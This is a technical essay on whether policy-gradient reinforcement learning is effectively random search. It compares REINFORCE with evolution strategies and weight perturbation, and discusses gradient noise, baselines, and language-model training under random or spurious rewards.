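### Natural selection and the information bottleneck

Arguments about AI often contrast gradient descent with natural selection. In the online conversation *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the writers Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could learn moral rules as children do. Yudkowsky thought that children depend on innate machinery that evolution built and that gradient descent would not reproduce. Alexander asked him to explain how the two processes differ.

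Yudkowsky's answer was "the size of the information bottleneck". The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits to record, which brings the whole genome to 750 megabytes. He supposed that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest controls the wiring of the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes to specify a brain with 100 trillion synapses. Anything innate has to fit into this space, and it gets there through random mutations, each of which may need hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through the population. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a large network directly. A model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, about 2,700 times Yudkowsky's figure for the brain's wiring instructions.

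Yudkowsky stresses how slow random mutation is, and it is a case of uninformed guessing. But a bottleneck limits how much the search can store, which is separate from all four kinds of blindness. Whitelam's algorithm mutates a network's weights directly, so no genome limits what it can store, yet it has no gradient to follow and no foresight. Gradient descent on a tiny network would have a gradient to follow but also a very tight bottleneck.

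Several readers who commented on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* objected that comparing evolution to training pairs the wrong processes. In their view, the genome resembles the code that engineers write before training begins, since it specifies an architecture, learning rules and a reward function. Evolution would then correspond to AI research, and a child's learning to training. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that one generation of animals performs many billions of learning steps, but what the animals learn is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation, whereas a neural network's weights keep what each training step adds.

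The strength of the objection depends partly on how much of human behaviour is innate. In reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question posted by CuriousApe11 (2023), Steven Byrnes argued that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, which then learns within a lifetime. He placed Yudkowsky closer to psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, the 7.5 megabytes describe a learner, and we can infer little from them about how much it can come to know.

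On either view, REINFORCE doesn't have the genome's bottleneck, because its updates can reach every weight in the network. It is limited instead by the reward, since a right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit of information per episode, however many tokens the episode contains or weights the update changes.

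## The argument that policy gradient is random search

In 2018 Benjamin Recht, who works on optimisation and control at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a series of blog posts about reinforcement learning as an outsider to the field. In the sixth, *The Policy of Truth*, he calls policy gradient "nothing more than random search dressed up in mathematical symbols and lingo". By random search he means, in effect, evolution strategies, which move a list of numbers towards the random changes that scored well.

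### Recht's premises

REINFORCE evaluates the reward but never computes its slope. Recht concludes from this that it can't compete with a method that has the slope. He thinks it does badly even against finite differences, a method that slightly changes each input to the reward, one at a time, and measures how much the reward changes.

He also argues that the randomness is the designer's choice and not part of the problem. If one action is best, a policy that always takes it earns at least as much as any random policy. Designers of robot controllers often add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to each action, and such a policy can never settle on the best one. The premise holds for the control problems Recht has in mind, but his survey, Recht (2018), *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, notes that random policies can be optimal elsewhere, for example in zero-sum games or when the controller sees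 only part of the state. The premise also matters less for a language model, because training can push a token's probability arbitrarily close to 1.

The mathematical argument is that REINFORCE's estimates become very large and noisy as the number of dimensions grows. Recht shows this with the example below.

Finally, he claims that simpler methods do just as well as policy gradient. He reasons that if genetic algorithms can match it, then policy gradient is probably a poor implementation of random search. He predicts that wherever policy gradient succeeds, a much simpler and more robust algorithm will match or beat it.

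### A quadratic in 100 dimensions

Suppose a learner has to choose *u*, a list of *d* numbers, and receives the reward

*R*(*u*) = −‖*u* − *z*‖²

which is minus the squared distance from *u* to a target *z*. There are no states and each episode is a single choice. The policy draws *u* from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ in every dimension, and REINFORCE adjusts θ. Take *d* = 100 and σ = 1, start at θ = 0, and put the target at a distance of 1.

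The expected reward is −‖θ − *z*‖² − σ²*d*. At θ = 0 its gradient is 2*z*, which has length 2 and points straight at the target. The term σ²*d* is the expected reward lost to the policy's randomness. Even at θ = *z*, the policy's average reward is −100, while a policy that always chose *z* would get 0.

REINFORCE doesn't have this gradient and has to estimate it from samples. The score function of the normal distribution is (*u* − θ)/σ², so if the policy samples the point ω, the estimate is

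*g* = −‖ω − *z*‖² ω / σ²

In 100 dimensions nearly every sampled point lies about 10 units from the origin, because the squares of 100 standard normal numbers add up to about 100. Its direction is nearly at right angles to the target's. The reward is therefore about −101 wherever the point lands, and the estimate is an arrow roughly 1,000 units long that points away from the sample. The exact mean of its squared length is

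*d*(*d* + 2)(*d* + 4) + 2*d*(*d* + 2) + *d* + 4(*d* + 2) = 1,081,708

The square root is about 1,040, which is 520 times the length of the true gradient. These arrows still average exactly 2*z*, but only because samples on the target's side earn slightly better rewards and so push θ away slightly less.

For other settings, Recht gives the typical length as roughly σ*d*^1.5 + *d*^0.5‖*z*‖/σ. The second term should contain ‖*z*‖². The reward has a size of about σ²*d* + ‖*z*‖² and the score function has a length of about √*d*/σ, and multiplying them gives

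σ*d*^1.5 + *d*^0.5‖*z*‖²/σ

The units confirm this. If *u* is in metres, the gradient must be in metres too, but Recht's second term has no units. The slip makes no difference when the target's distance is 1, but at a distance of 10 the second term is 1,000, not 100. The survey and the notes for a Berkeley lecture, EE227C's *Black-box optimization and reinforcement learning*, repeat the formula without the square.

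### What a baseline repairs

The policy's average reward in this example is −101. If we subtract it as a baseline, the multiplier on the score function goes from being about −101 every time to varying around zero with a standard deviation of about 14. The typical length of an estimate falls from 1,040 to 146. The best constant baseline, −103, would reduce it only to 144.

A two-sided difference does better. The learner evaluates both ω and −ω, and uses half the difference between their rewards as the multiplier. Both points are equally far from the origin, so the part of the reward that depends on that distance cancels, and only the part that depends on the target remains. The typical length is now 20.

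The table gives root-mean-square lengths for σ = 1 and a target at distance 1. The third column is the noise scale, the number of samples that must be averaged for the signal to match the noise.

| Estimate | Length, *d* = 100 | Reward evaluations to match noise, *d* = 100 | Length, *d* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 2 | – | 2 |
| No baseline | 1,040 | 270,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average reward as baseline | 146 | 5,300 | 14,100 |
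| Two-sided difference | 20 | 202 (101 pairs) | 200 |

Recht also objects that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting a million from each slows the algorithm down by a factor of a million, even though the best action stays the same. A baseline answers this objection completely because it cancels the change, as it does when 10 is added to both rewards in the two-action example. In the quadratic example, the subtraction would raise the typical length to about 10 million without a baseline, but leave it at 146 with the average reward as baseline. In practice the algorithm has to estimate the average reward, but a handful of samples removes most of the offset.

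The objection about dimension holds in a weaker form. The length of the gradient estimate grows as *d*^1.5 without a baseline, as *d* with the average reward as baseline, and as √*d* with a two-sided difference, while the length of the true gradient stays at 2. Recht is also right about finite differences in this case. Because the function is quadratic, measuring the reward a step either side of the starting point in each of the 100 dimensions would give the exact gradient in 200 evaluations. Two-sided random search needs 202 evaluations just for the signal to match the noise.

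The amount of randomness matters as well. Damek Davis, in *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*, reworked the example so that the policy also learns σ. The variance of the estimate contains a factor of *d*/σ², so it can become very large as σ shrinks, unless the differences in reward shrink too. Davis ran the method in one dimension with a target of 5. When the rewards were noisy, learning was highly unstable without a baseline and steady with one. He also tried a sparse reward, 1 within half a unit of the target and 0 elsewhere. For a long time the mean hardly moved while σ grew, and the policy converged on the target only after it had found the rewarded region.

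Recht's conclusion follows almost automatically for the quadratic because the parameters θ are the centre of the distribution that *u* comes from. Adding noise to the action is therefore the same as adding noise to the parameters, so REINFORCE is random search in this case. In a neural network, by contrast, the policy adds randomness to the actions, and backpropagation computes how each weight affected the probabilities of those actions. The survey presents the two methods as one general algorithm with different sampling distributions, and says that random search "uses much less structure from the problem".

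### Recht's correction

Recht also compared the methods on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Policy gradient did very badly in his first test. A reader, Pavel Christof, then suggested replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter using running averages of its recent gradients.

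Recht reported in *Updates on Policy Gradients* that Christof was right. With Adam and a fix for a small bug in the random search code, policy gradient's median performance came close to that of random search but was still slightly worse. Neither he nor Christof could get plain gradient descent to converge. Much of the original gap therefore came from the update rule, not from how REINFORCE estimates the gradient.

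Both methods still did worse than sampling controllers uniformly and keeping the best. That can only happen when the controller has very few parameters, so we can learn little from the test about larger problems. They were also orders of magnitude worse than fitting a model of the system to data and computing the best controller for that model.

Recht then tried a harder case, a rough model of three server racks that heat up and need cooling. Policy gradient worked with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and got worse with another, although every other setting was the same. Random search did better but often found unstable controllers, which would let the temperatures rise out of control. Recht wouldn't use either method in a data centre. His more basic objection is to learning to control a system without modelling it, and it applies equally to both methods.

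Several people told Recht that he was attacking a strawman, because practitioners add baselines and special solvers to REINFORCE. He replied by asking why it still lost to plain random search. He also worried that researchers could be fitting the algorithm to one small example with every addition. That worry is fair, but it also applies to random search, as his group's next experiment shows.

### Random search on simulated robots

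Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, tested random search on six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. At the time, researchers usually trained neural networks for these tasks, but Mania and colleagues used linear policies, which multiply the robot's state, such as its joint angles and speeds, by a single matrix to get the action.

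Their algorithm draws several random matrices. For each one, it runs one episode with a small multiple of the matrix added to the policy and another with the same multiple subtracted. It then moves the policy along the average of the matrices, each weighted by the difference between its two rewards, which is the two-sided difference from the quadratic example. The basic version also divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards. The full version puts the state variables on a common scale and ignores matrices for which neither episode scored well.

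The table shows how many episodes each method needed to reach a set reward. Results for random search are averaged over three seeds, and those for natural policy gradient are the better of two versions. Natural policy gradient is a relative of REINFORCE that rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits this change at every update, and was used here to train a neural network.

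| Robot | Random search, basic | Random search, full | Natural policy gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 427 | 1,450 | Not reached |
| Hopper | 89,493 | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,240 | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 392,000 | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 101,066 | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | Not reached | 142,600 | About 130,000 | Unknown |

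The full version beat natural policy gradient on every robot except Humanoid, where the two performed about equally. It also beat TRPO on every robot where the two could be compared, except Walker2d. It used at least 15 times less computation than competing methods.

These results support Recht's claim that a simpler method can do as well. But Recht also criticized policy gradient for needing lots of tricks to work well, and the simpler method needed some too. Its basic version took 45 times as many episodes as the full version on Hopper, and it failed on Humanoid.

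The comparison also favors random search more than it appears to. Mania and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each robot and reported the best, without counting the episodes used to test the others. They took the figures for the competing methods from earlier papers. They raise the problem of uncounted tuning and argue that it affects most published results in the field.

In a rerun of the chosen settings with 100 seeds, random search trained a successful policy about 70% of the time on five of the robots but only 20% on Walker2d. Some Humanoid policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

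The claims became more cautious between versions. The preprint, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, claimed to dispel the belief that searching over a policy's parameters needs more samples than exploring through actions. The conference paper placed more emphasis on how unreliable the benchmarks were. In a blog post about the experiment, Recht (2018) wrote that the only reasonable conclusion was that these tasks are easy. Earlier work supported this, since natural policy gradient had also solved them with linear policies. A tie on easy tasks is weak evidence that two algorithms are the same, because many different methods can solve an easy task.

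### Evolution strategies on neural networks

A year earlier, Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI had tried random search on networks with many more weights. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they applied evolution strategies to policy networks, adding Gaussian noise to every weight. They too evaluated the noisy copies in mirrored pairs, and they replaced the raw rewards with ranks so that a few extreme scores couldn't dominate a step.

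Evolution strategies and TRPO were compared on the simulated robots, using the same network for both. To match TRPO's final performance, evolution strategies needed 0.3 times as much data as TRPO on Swimmer and 0.58 times as much on HalfCheetah, but about 7 times as much on Hopper and 8 times as much on Walker2d.

They also used evolution strategies to train networks to play 51 Atari games and compared the scores with published results for A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They used a billion frames of play per game, compared with A3C's 320 million, but required about the same amount of computation because they don't need backpropagation or a critic.

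The main advantage of evolution strategies was speed on many machines. The computers generate the same random noise from shared seeds, so each one sends the others only the score of its episode instead of a gradient with an entry for every weight. Salimans and colleagues trained the Humanoid robot to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores.

Salimans and colleagues argue that evolution strategies can train networks with many weights, even though noise grows with dimension, because the relevant dimension is the effective dimension of the problem, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. Suppose a linear model predicts a number from ten inputs, and we feed it every input twice. It now has twenty weights, but its prediction depends only on the sum of each pair of weights. Evolution strategies would learn just as fast as before once we had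 rescaled the noise and the learning rate. In their Atari experiments, a larger network did slightly better on average than a smaller one.

The method depended on how the network responded to noise. On some Atari games, most noisy copies of a standard network chose the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores provided little to learn from. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by normalising the network's internal signals, which made its actions more sensitive to small differences in the image.

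### How closely random search follows the gradient

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) checked such estimates against the true gradient on a supervised task, recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where backpropagation can compute that gradient for any batch of images. They trained a network with 3,274,634 weights using evolution strategies, with 10,000 noisy copies per update, and compared each estimate with the true gradient for the same 50 images.

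The correlation between the evolution strategies' gradient estimates and the true gradients averaged only 3.9%. Even so, after 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, against 98.69% for ordinary gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues then added enough random noise to true gradients to bring the correlation down to the same level. Training on these noisy gradients gave almost exactly the same learning curve, down to the small fluctuations, so on this task evolution strategies behaved like very noisy gradient descent.

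For comparison, the true gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%. Judging by the noisy-gradient model, a correlation of 20% would be enough for evolution strategies to come close to ordinary training, with an accuracy of 98.99% compared with 99.11% after 40,000 updates. Reaching 20% took about 274,000 noisy copies per update.

The arithmetic of the quadratic example accounts for these figures. When the noise is small, averaging *m* two-sided differences in *d* dimensions should give a correlation with the true gradient of about

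√(*m* / (*m* + *d* + 1))

If the 10,000 copies were 5,000 mirrored pairs, as in the method of Salimans and colleagues, the formula gives 3.9%. For 274,000 copies, or 137,000 pairs, it gives 20%. The effective dimension may determine how accurate the estimate needs to be for the task, but the estimate's actual accuracy depends on the full number of weights.

So a very poor estimate of the gradient can still train a network, but it takes far more computation. The 2,000 updates required 20 million evaluations of noisy copies, while gradient descent needed 2,000 forward and backward passes. If a forward and backward pass together take about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, evolution strategies used roughly 3,000 times as much computation as gradient descent. The reward was also unusually informative, because it was the cross-entropy loss, which the program could calculate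 exactly for each batch. A right-or-wrong mark at the end of an episode would have made the estimates noisier.

Zhang and colleagues argue that evolution strategies compare better with gradient methods in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because policy-gradient methods, like evolution strategies, have only a noisy estimate of the gradient. They don't recommend evolution strategies for supervised learning.

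### From robots to large networks

The robot results come from small policies. Walker2d's state has 17 numbers and its action has 6, so the linear policy that Mania and colleagues trained has 102 weights. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2018) replied directly to Recht's group in *Exploration in Action Space*, arguing that random search over weights has the advantage only when the weights are few compared with the number of action dimensions times the horizon. A Walker2d episode lasts about 1,000 steps, so a method that explores through its actions draws about 6,000 random numbers per episode, while one that explores through its weights draws 102. Random search should therefore do well on Walker2d, but a language model with billions of weights is a very different case.

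By the formula above, a network with a billion weights would need about 1.5 million mirrored pairs per update to reach a correlation of 3.9%, and each pair requires two full evaluations. Random search might still work at this scale, because a much lower correlation might be enough if the effective dimension is small. A forum post, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, describes a September 2025 paper that reported success with evolution strategies on billion-parameter language models. The robot experiments can't settle whether random search works at this scale, because a linear policy with 102 weights gives no indication of how low the effective dimension of a language model's task might be.

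## What the model's own gradients contribute

REINFORCE uses backpropagation to compute exactly how every weight affects the probability of the tokens the model sampled, so it doesn't have to change weights by trial, as random search over weights does. This is the best argument against calling the method blind. The best argument for calling it blind is that these gradients contain information only about how to make a behaviour more likely, not about whether the behaviour is good.

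### What backpropagation computes

Suppose the last layer of the small model in the "7 × 8" example receives three numbers from the layers below: 2, −1 and 0. It has nine weights, one for each pair of an input and a candidate answer, and each candidate's logit is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. If the model samples 56, the score function with respect to the logits is −0.5 for 54, +0.7 for 56 and −0.2 for 63. Multiplying these by the inputs gives the score function for the weights:

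| Candidate | Weight on input 2 | Weight on input −1 | Weight on input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 56 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 63 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column is zero because those three weights had no effect on the choice. Backpropagation repeats this calculation for every layer below. Evolution strategies would add noise to all nine weights, and would have to average over many noisy copies to show that three of them had no effect.

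In a large model the difference is much greater. Suppose the model has 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. At any one position in a response, the weights affect the next token only through 50,000 logits, so small changes to the weights can affect its probabilities in fewer than 50,000 independent ways. A random change spreads over 7 billion dimensions, nearly all of which leave those probabilities unchanged. The score function has no component in those dimensions.

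### What the reward adds

The score function doesn't depend on the reward, so the direction of the update from a single response is fixed, apart from its sign, before the answer is graded. The reward determines only that sign and scales the step.

The marks have more influence when the model samples several responses. Eight responses give eight score functions, and the marks determine how to combine them. Of the 256 possible patterns of right and wrong, all right and all wrong produce no update when the algorithm subtracts the group average, and the other 254 each produce a different combination. The direction of a batch update therefore depends on the reward, but the update always combines the score functions of the sampled responses. A response outside the sample can become more likely only because it shares weights with those eight.

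### Reversed, random and lucky marks

Suppose a bug makes the checker give 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. Each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, so every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. Backpropagation is just as precise as before, but the update is exactly reversed. In the "7 × 8" example, one average step of size 1 on the logits raises the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.37 with correct rewards and lowers it to 0.23 with reversed ones.

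Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open mathematics model. They trained it on randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct marks steadily improved its accuracy, while reversed marks quickly reduced its mathematical ability.

Now suppose the checker marks each response by coin toss. The marks are independent of the responses, so the average update is zero, but the individual updates are not. In the "7 × 8" example, with a baseline of 0.5, the typical update to the logits has a length of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the true gradient of the pass rate. Each update moves the policy in a random direction, making some sampled answer more or less likely regardless of whether it is correct.

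A harder case for the method is a response that contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer. GRPO gives all of its tokens the same positive advantage, so the update makes the wrong step more likely too. Whether this does lasting harm depends on how the step usually turns out. Suppose that at some point in a solution the model takes a sound step with probability 0.7 and a faulty one with probability 0.3. After the sound step it reaches the right answer 60% of the time, and after the faulty one 10% of the time. Four things can happen:

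| Step | Final answer | Probability | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 0.42 | Sound step |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.28 | Faulty step |
| Faulty | Right | 0.03 | Faulty step |
| Faulty | Wrong | 0.27 | Sound step |

With the average reward as baseline, 31% of responses push the model towards the faulty step. In most of these, the model took the sound step but made a mistake later. The rest took the faulty step and reached the correct answer by luck. The average update still favours the sound step, because it leads to a correct answer more often.

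But outcome rewards can correct an error only to the extent that the error changes the final mark. If the faulty step is a false remark that the rest of the solution never uses, the model succeeds equally often with and without it, so the average update does not discourage it.

### Training on random marks

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using several kinds of reward, including random ones. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which it scored 49.4% before training.

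| A response earned 1 if | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The third reward was given only for one particular wrong answer to each problem, whereas a reversed checker would reward any wrong answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced mostly correct reasoning.

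The effect depended heavily on the model. On Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo2, random marks mostly had no effect or reduced accuracy, while correct marks still helped. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, the rewards other than correct marks changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

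Because coin tosses contain no information about the answers, the ability behind the extra 21.4 points must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues identified writing Python code as one likely part of that ability. Before training, 65% of the model's responses included Python code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses with code and 28.0% on the rest. Training on random marks raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

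Making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python" gave much of the same benefit without training, raising its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

### Why coin tosses could move the model one way

An average update of zero doesn't explain why training increases one habit so consistently. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping is responsible. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which a probability can't reach, so it never applies. The lower limits, 0.016 and 0.72, apply to both tokens. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but clipping cancels some of the upward pushes on rare tokens and none of those on very common ones, so the net effect favours what the model already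 tended to do.

They tested this by turning clipping off, and by making only one update per batch so that clipping never applied. Without clipping, random marks gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping can't explain the gains.

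The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. Under random marks the unclipped part averages to zero, so its cumulative effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while that of a consistent bias grows linearly. A bias one seventeenth as large would match it after about 17² (roughly 300) updates, so it could matter within a normal training run.

Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters more. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved under random rewards, although Shao and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models didn't. A smaller Qwen model did not make similar gains, and the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much when they trained it on harder problems from past AIME exams.

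Their explanation is that random marks do less damage to a strong model. If *n* of 16 responses are correct, accurate marks give those responses a total advantage of *n*(16 − *n*)/16 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With random marks, that total averages zero, so the loss is 4 when 8 responses are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve, because random marks give correct responses no advantage on average at any pass rate.

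Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It never did so on a set of problems released in 2025. On randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation, and argues that changes in particular layers of the network make the model switch to memorised answers.

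Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't fully explain the gain, because a contaminated Qwen model failed to improve while the distilled Llama did. This shows that contamination isn't enough to produce the gain, but not that a clean model would improve, since they report signs of contamination in both models used to make the distilled Llama.

Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low baseline. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply reduced the Qwen base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy it had without that format. In a related criticism of this and similar papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

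The mechanism is still disputed, but the experiments show that a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that a model has learned from its rewards. In their February 2026 revised abstract, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements". Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test is better evidence that rewards matter, because only correct rewards steadily improved the model in that test.

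### From perturbing weights to backpropagation

The value of the model's own gradients is easier to measure if we remove them in stages. Backpropagation needs no noise, provided that the loss has a nonzero gradient. Node perturbation adds noise to the outputs of the network's units and uses each unit's known inputs to work out how to change its weights. Weight perturbation is random search over the weights, with one noisy copy per update.

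Suppose a single layer with *N* inputs and *M* outputs has to match a target under squared-error loss, and we can measure exactly how a small perturbation changes the loss. All three methods give the correct gradient on average, but their estimates differ in size. The table shows the mean squared length of a single estimate divided by the squared length of the exact gradient for the same example. The last column is for a layer that takes a 28 × 28 image and has ten outputs.

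| Method | Where the noise enters | General formula | 784 inputs, 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | All *NM* weights | *NM* + 2 | 7,842 |
| Node perturbation | *M* outputs | *M* + 2 | 12 |
| Backpropagation | Nowhere | 1 | 1 |

If the average loss curves equally in all directions, the best step size shrinks in the same proportion, so these figures also measure how many times slower each method learns than backpropagation. Adding the noise to a layer's outputs instead of its weights removes nearly all of the slowdown when the layer has few outputs.

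Roberts and Tedrake, in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analysed weight perturbation in more detail. They divided the average squared length of the part of the update that lies along the gradient by that of the part at right angles to it. With Gaussian noise and *N* parameters, this signal-to-noise ratio is

3 / (*N* − 1)

For a pure random walk, which ignores the results, the ratio is 1/(*N* − 1). The difference from weight perturbation looks small because the ratio squares the update, which discards its sign. When measurements are exact, every small weight-perturbation update has a downhill component, while half the steps of a random walk go uphill.

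The advantage shrinks if the measurements are noisy. The ratio then becomes

(φ + 3) / ((*N* − 1)(φ + 1))

where φ is the variance of the measurement noise, plus the squared error of the baseline, divided by the variance that the perturbations themselves cause in the result. If the pass rate is 0.3, a typical perturbation changes it by 0.001 and each copy gets one right-or-wrong mark, φ is about 210,000 even with a perfect baseline. A single update is then practically indistinguishable from a step in a random walk.

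Roberts and Tedrake tested this formula with only 2 to 10 parameters, but both the ratio and the progress after 100 updates fell steadily as they added more. They also point out that weight perturbation with Gaussian noise is a case of REINFORCE in which the "action" is the choice of weights. Recht's claim that policy gradient is random search is therefore true of that version.

Node perturbation interests neuroscientists because a neuron probably lacks the information about its downstream connections that backpropagation requires. Portes, Schmid and Murray, in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, simulated a network learning to move a cursor. In one version, noise made each unit slightly more or less active. If more activity went with a better-than-expected reward, the learning rule changed the unit's incoming weights to make it more active in future. These updates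 were noisy but correct on average. A supervised rule that used an imperfect estimate of the downstream connections made less noisy but biased updates.

In a language model trained with REINFORCE, noise enters the gradient estimate only when the model samples a token. Backpropagation computes exact gradients through all the layers below that choice. But the model samples again at every token, so long responses contain much more of this noise than short ones.

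### When exploring through actions is cheaper

According to Vemula and colleagues' rule, exploring through actions is preferable when the number of parameters exceeds the number of action dimensions times the horizon. They derived this rule by comparing the lengths of the two gradient estimates for a linear policy in a system without randomness.

The first test of the idea used handwritten digits. A network with 21,840 weights received +1 for naming the right digit and −1 otherwise, and REINFORCE learned faster than random search over the weights. In a similar test on linear regression, REINFORCE's performance fell between those of random search and supervised learning.

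The next experiment used a control problem with 100 state variables and one action dimension, for which the rule predicts that random search should need fewer samples than REINFORCE once the horizon passes 100 steps. REINFORCE was consistently better up to 40 steps, and random search needed fewer samples only at 160. By then, REINFORCE's results varied greatly across random seeds.

The rule can be applied to a language model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 by counting each possible token as an action dimension. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product of vocabulary size and response length is 5 × 10⁷, about 1/140 of the number of parameters. For 65,536 tokens it is 3.3 × 10⁹, still less than half the number of parameters. The rule would favour REINFORCE in both cases, though only narrowly in the second.

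Nobody has proved the rule for this setting, and the same researchers' later analysis gives a different threshold. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived upper limits on the number of samples needed to reach a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most ε. With *d* parameters, *p* action dimensions and a horizon of *H*, the limits grow as

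- *d*²/ε³ for exploring through weights
- *p*²*H*⁴/ε⁴ for exploring through actions

Ignoring ε and the constants, exploring through actions is now preferable when *d* exceeds *pH*² rather than *pH*. It's also unclear what *p* should be for a language model. The proofs concern continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and in the digit experiment the researchers counted a choice among ten digits as one dimension. The table gives the threshold under each assumption, for comparison with 7 × 10⁹ parameters.

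| Threshold | 1,000 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *pH*, with *p* = 50,000 | 5 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| *pH*², with *p* = 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| *pH*, with *p* = 1 | 1,000 | 65,536 |
| *pH*², with *p* = 1 | 10⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁹ |

Exploring through actions does better in three of the four rows, but in the second row random search over the weights does better even at 1,000 tokens. A small ε would shift all the *pH*² comparisons further towards random search.

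The proof also assumes a deterministic policy and an algorithm that changes one action per episode at a random moment, whereas a language model samples every token. The analysis allows paired evaluations, which reduce noise, only for exploring through weights, because a robot can't return to exactly the same state to try a second action. A language model that isn't using tools can do so by restarting from any point in its text. Experiments with evolution strategies on large language models also suggest that the parameter count may exaggerate the difficulty of searching over weights.

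The dependence on the horizon is better supported. Vemula and colleagues found that exploring through actions beat random search on two simulated robots when episodes were short, but did worse when they were long. They also cite a proof by Tu and Recht that, for the linear quadratic regulator, methods that explore through actions must use more samples as the horizon grows.

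## How noise grows with the length of the episode

REINFORCE multiplies the score function of every token in a response by the same final reward, although perhaps only a few of the tokens affected that reward. The other tokens add only noise, and a longer response usually contains more of them.

### The noise scale

Let *g* be the true gradient of expected reward, and let *V* be the variance of the estimate from a single episode, added up over all the weights. The noise scale is

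ν = *V* / ‖*g*‖²

where ‖*g*‖² is the squared length of *g*. Averaging a batch of *B* independent episodes leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged and divides its variance by *B*. The average squared length of the batch estimate is therefore ‖*g*‖²(1 + ν/*B*), in which the 1 is signal and ν/*B* is noise. They are equal when the batch contains ν episodes.

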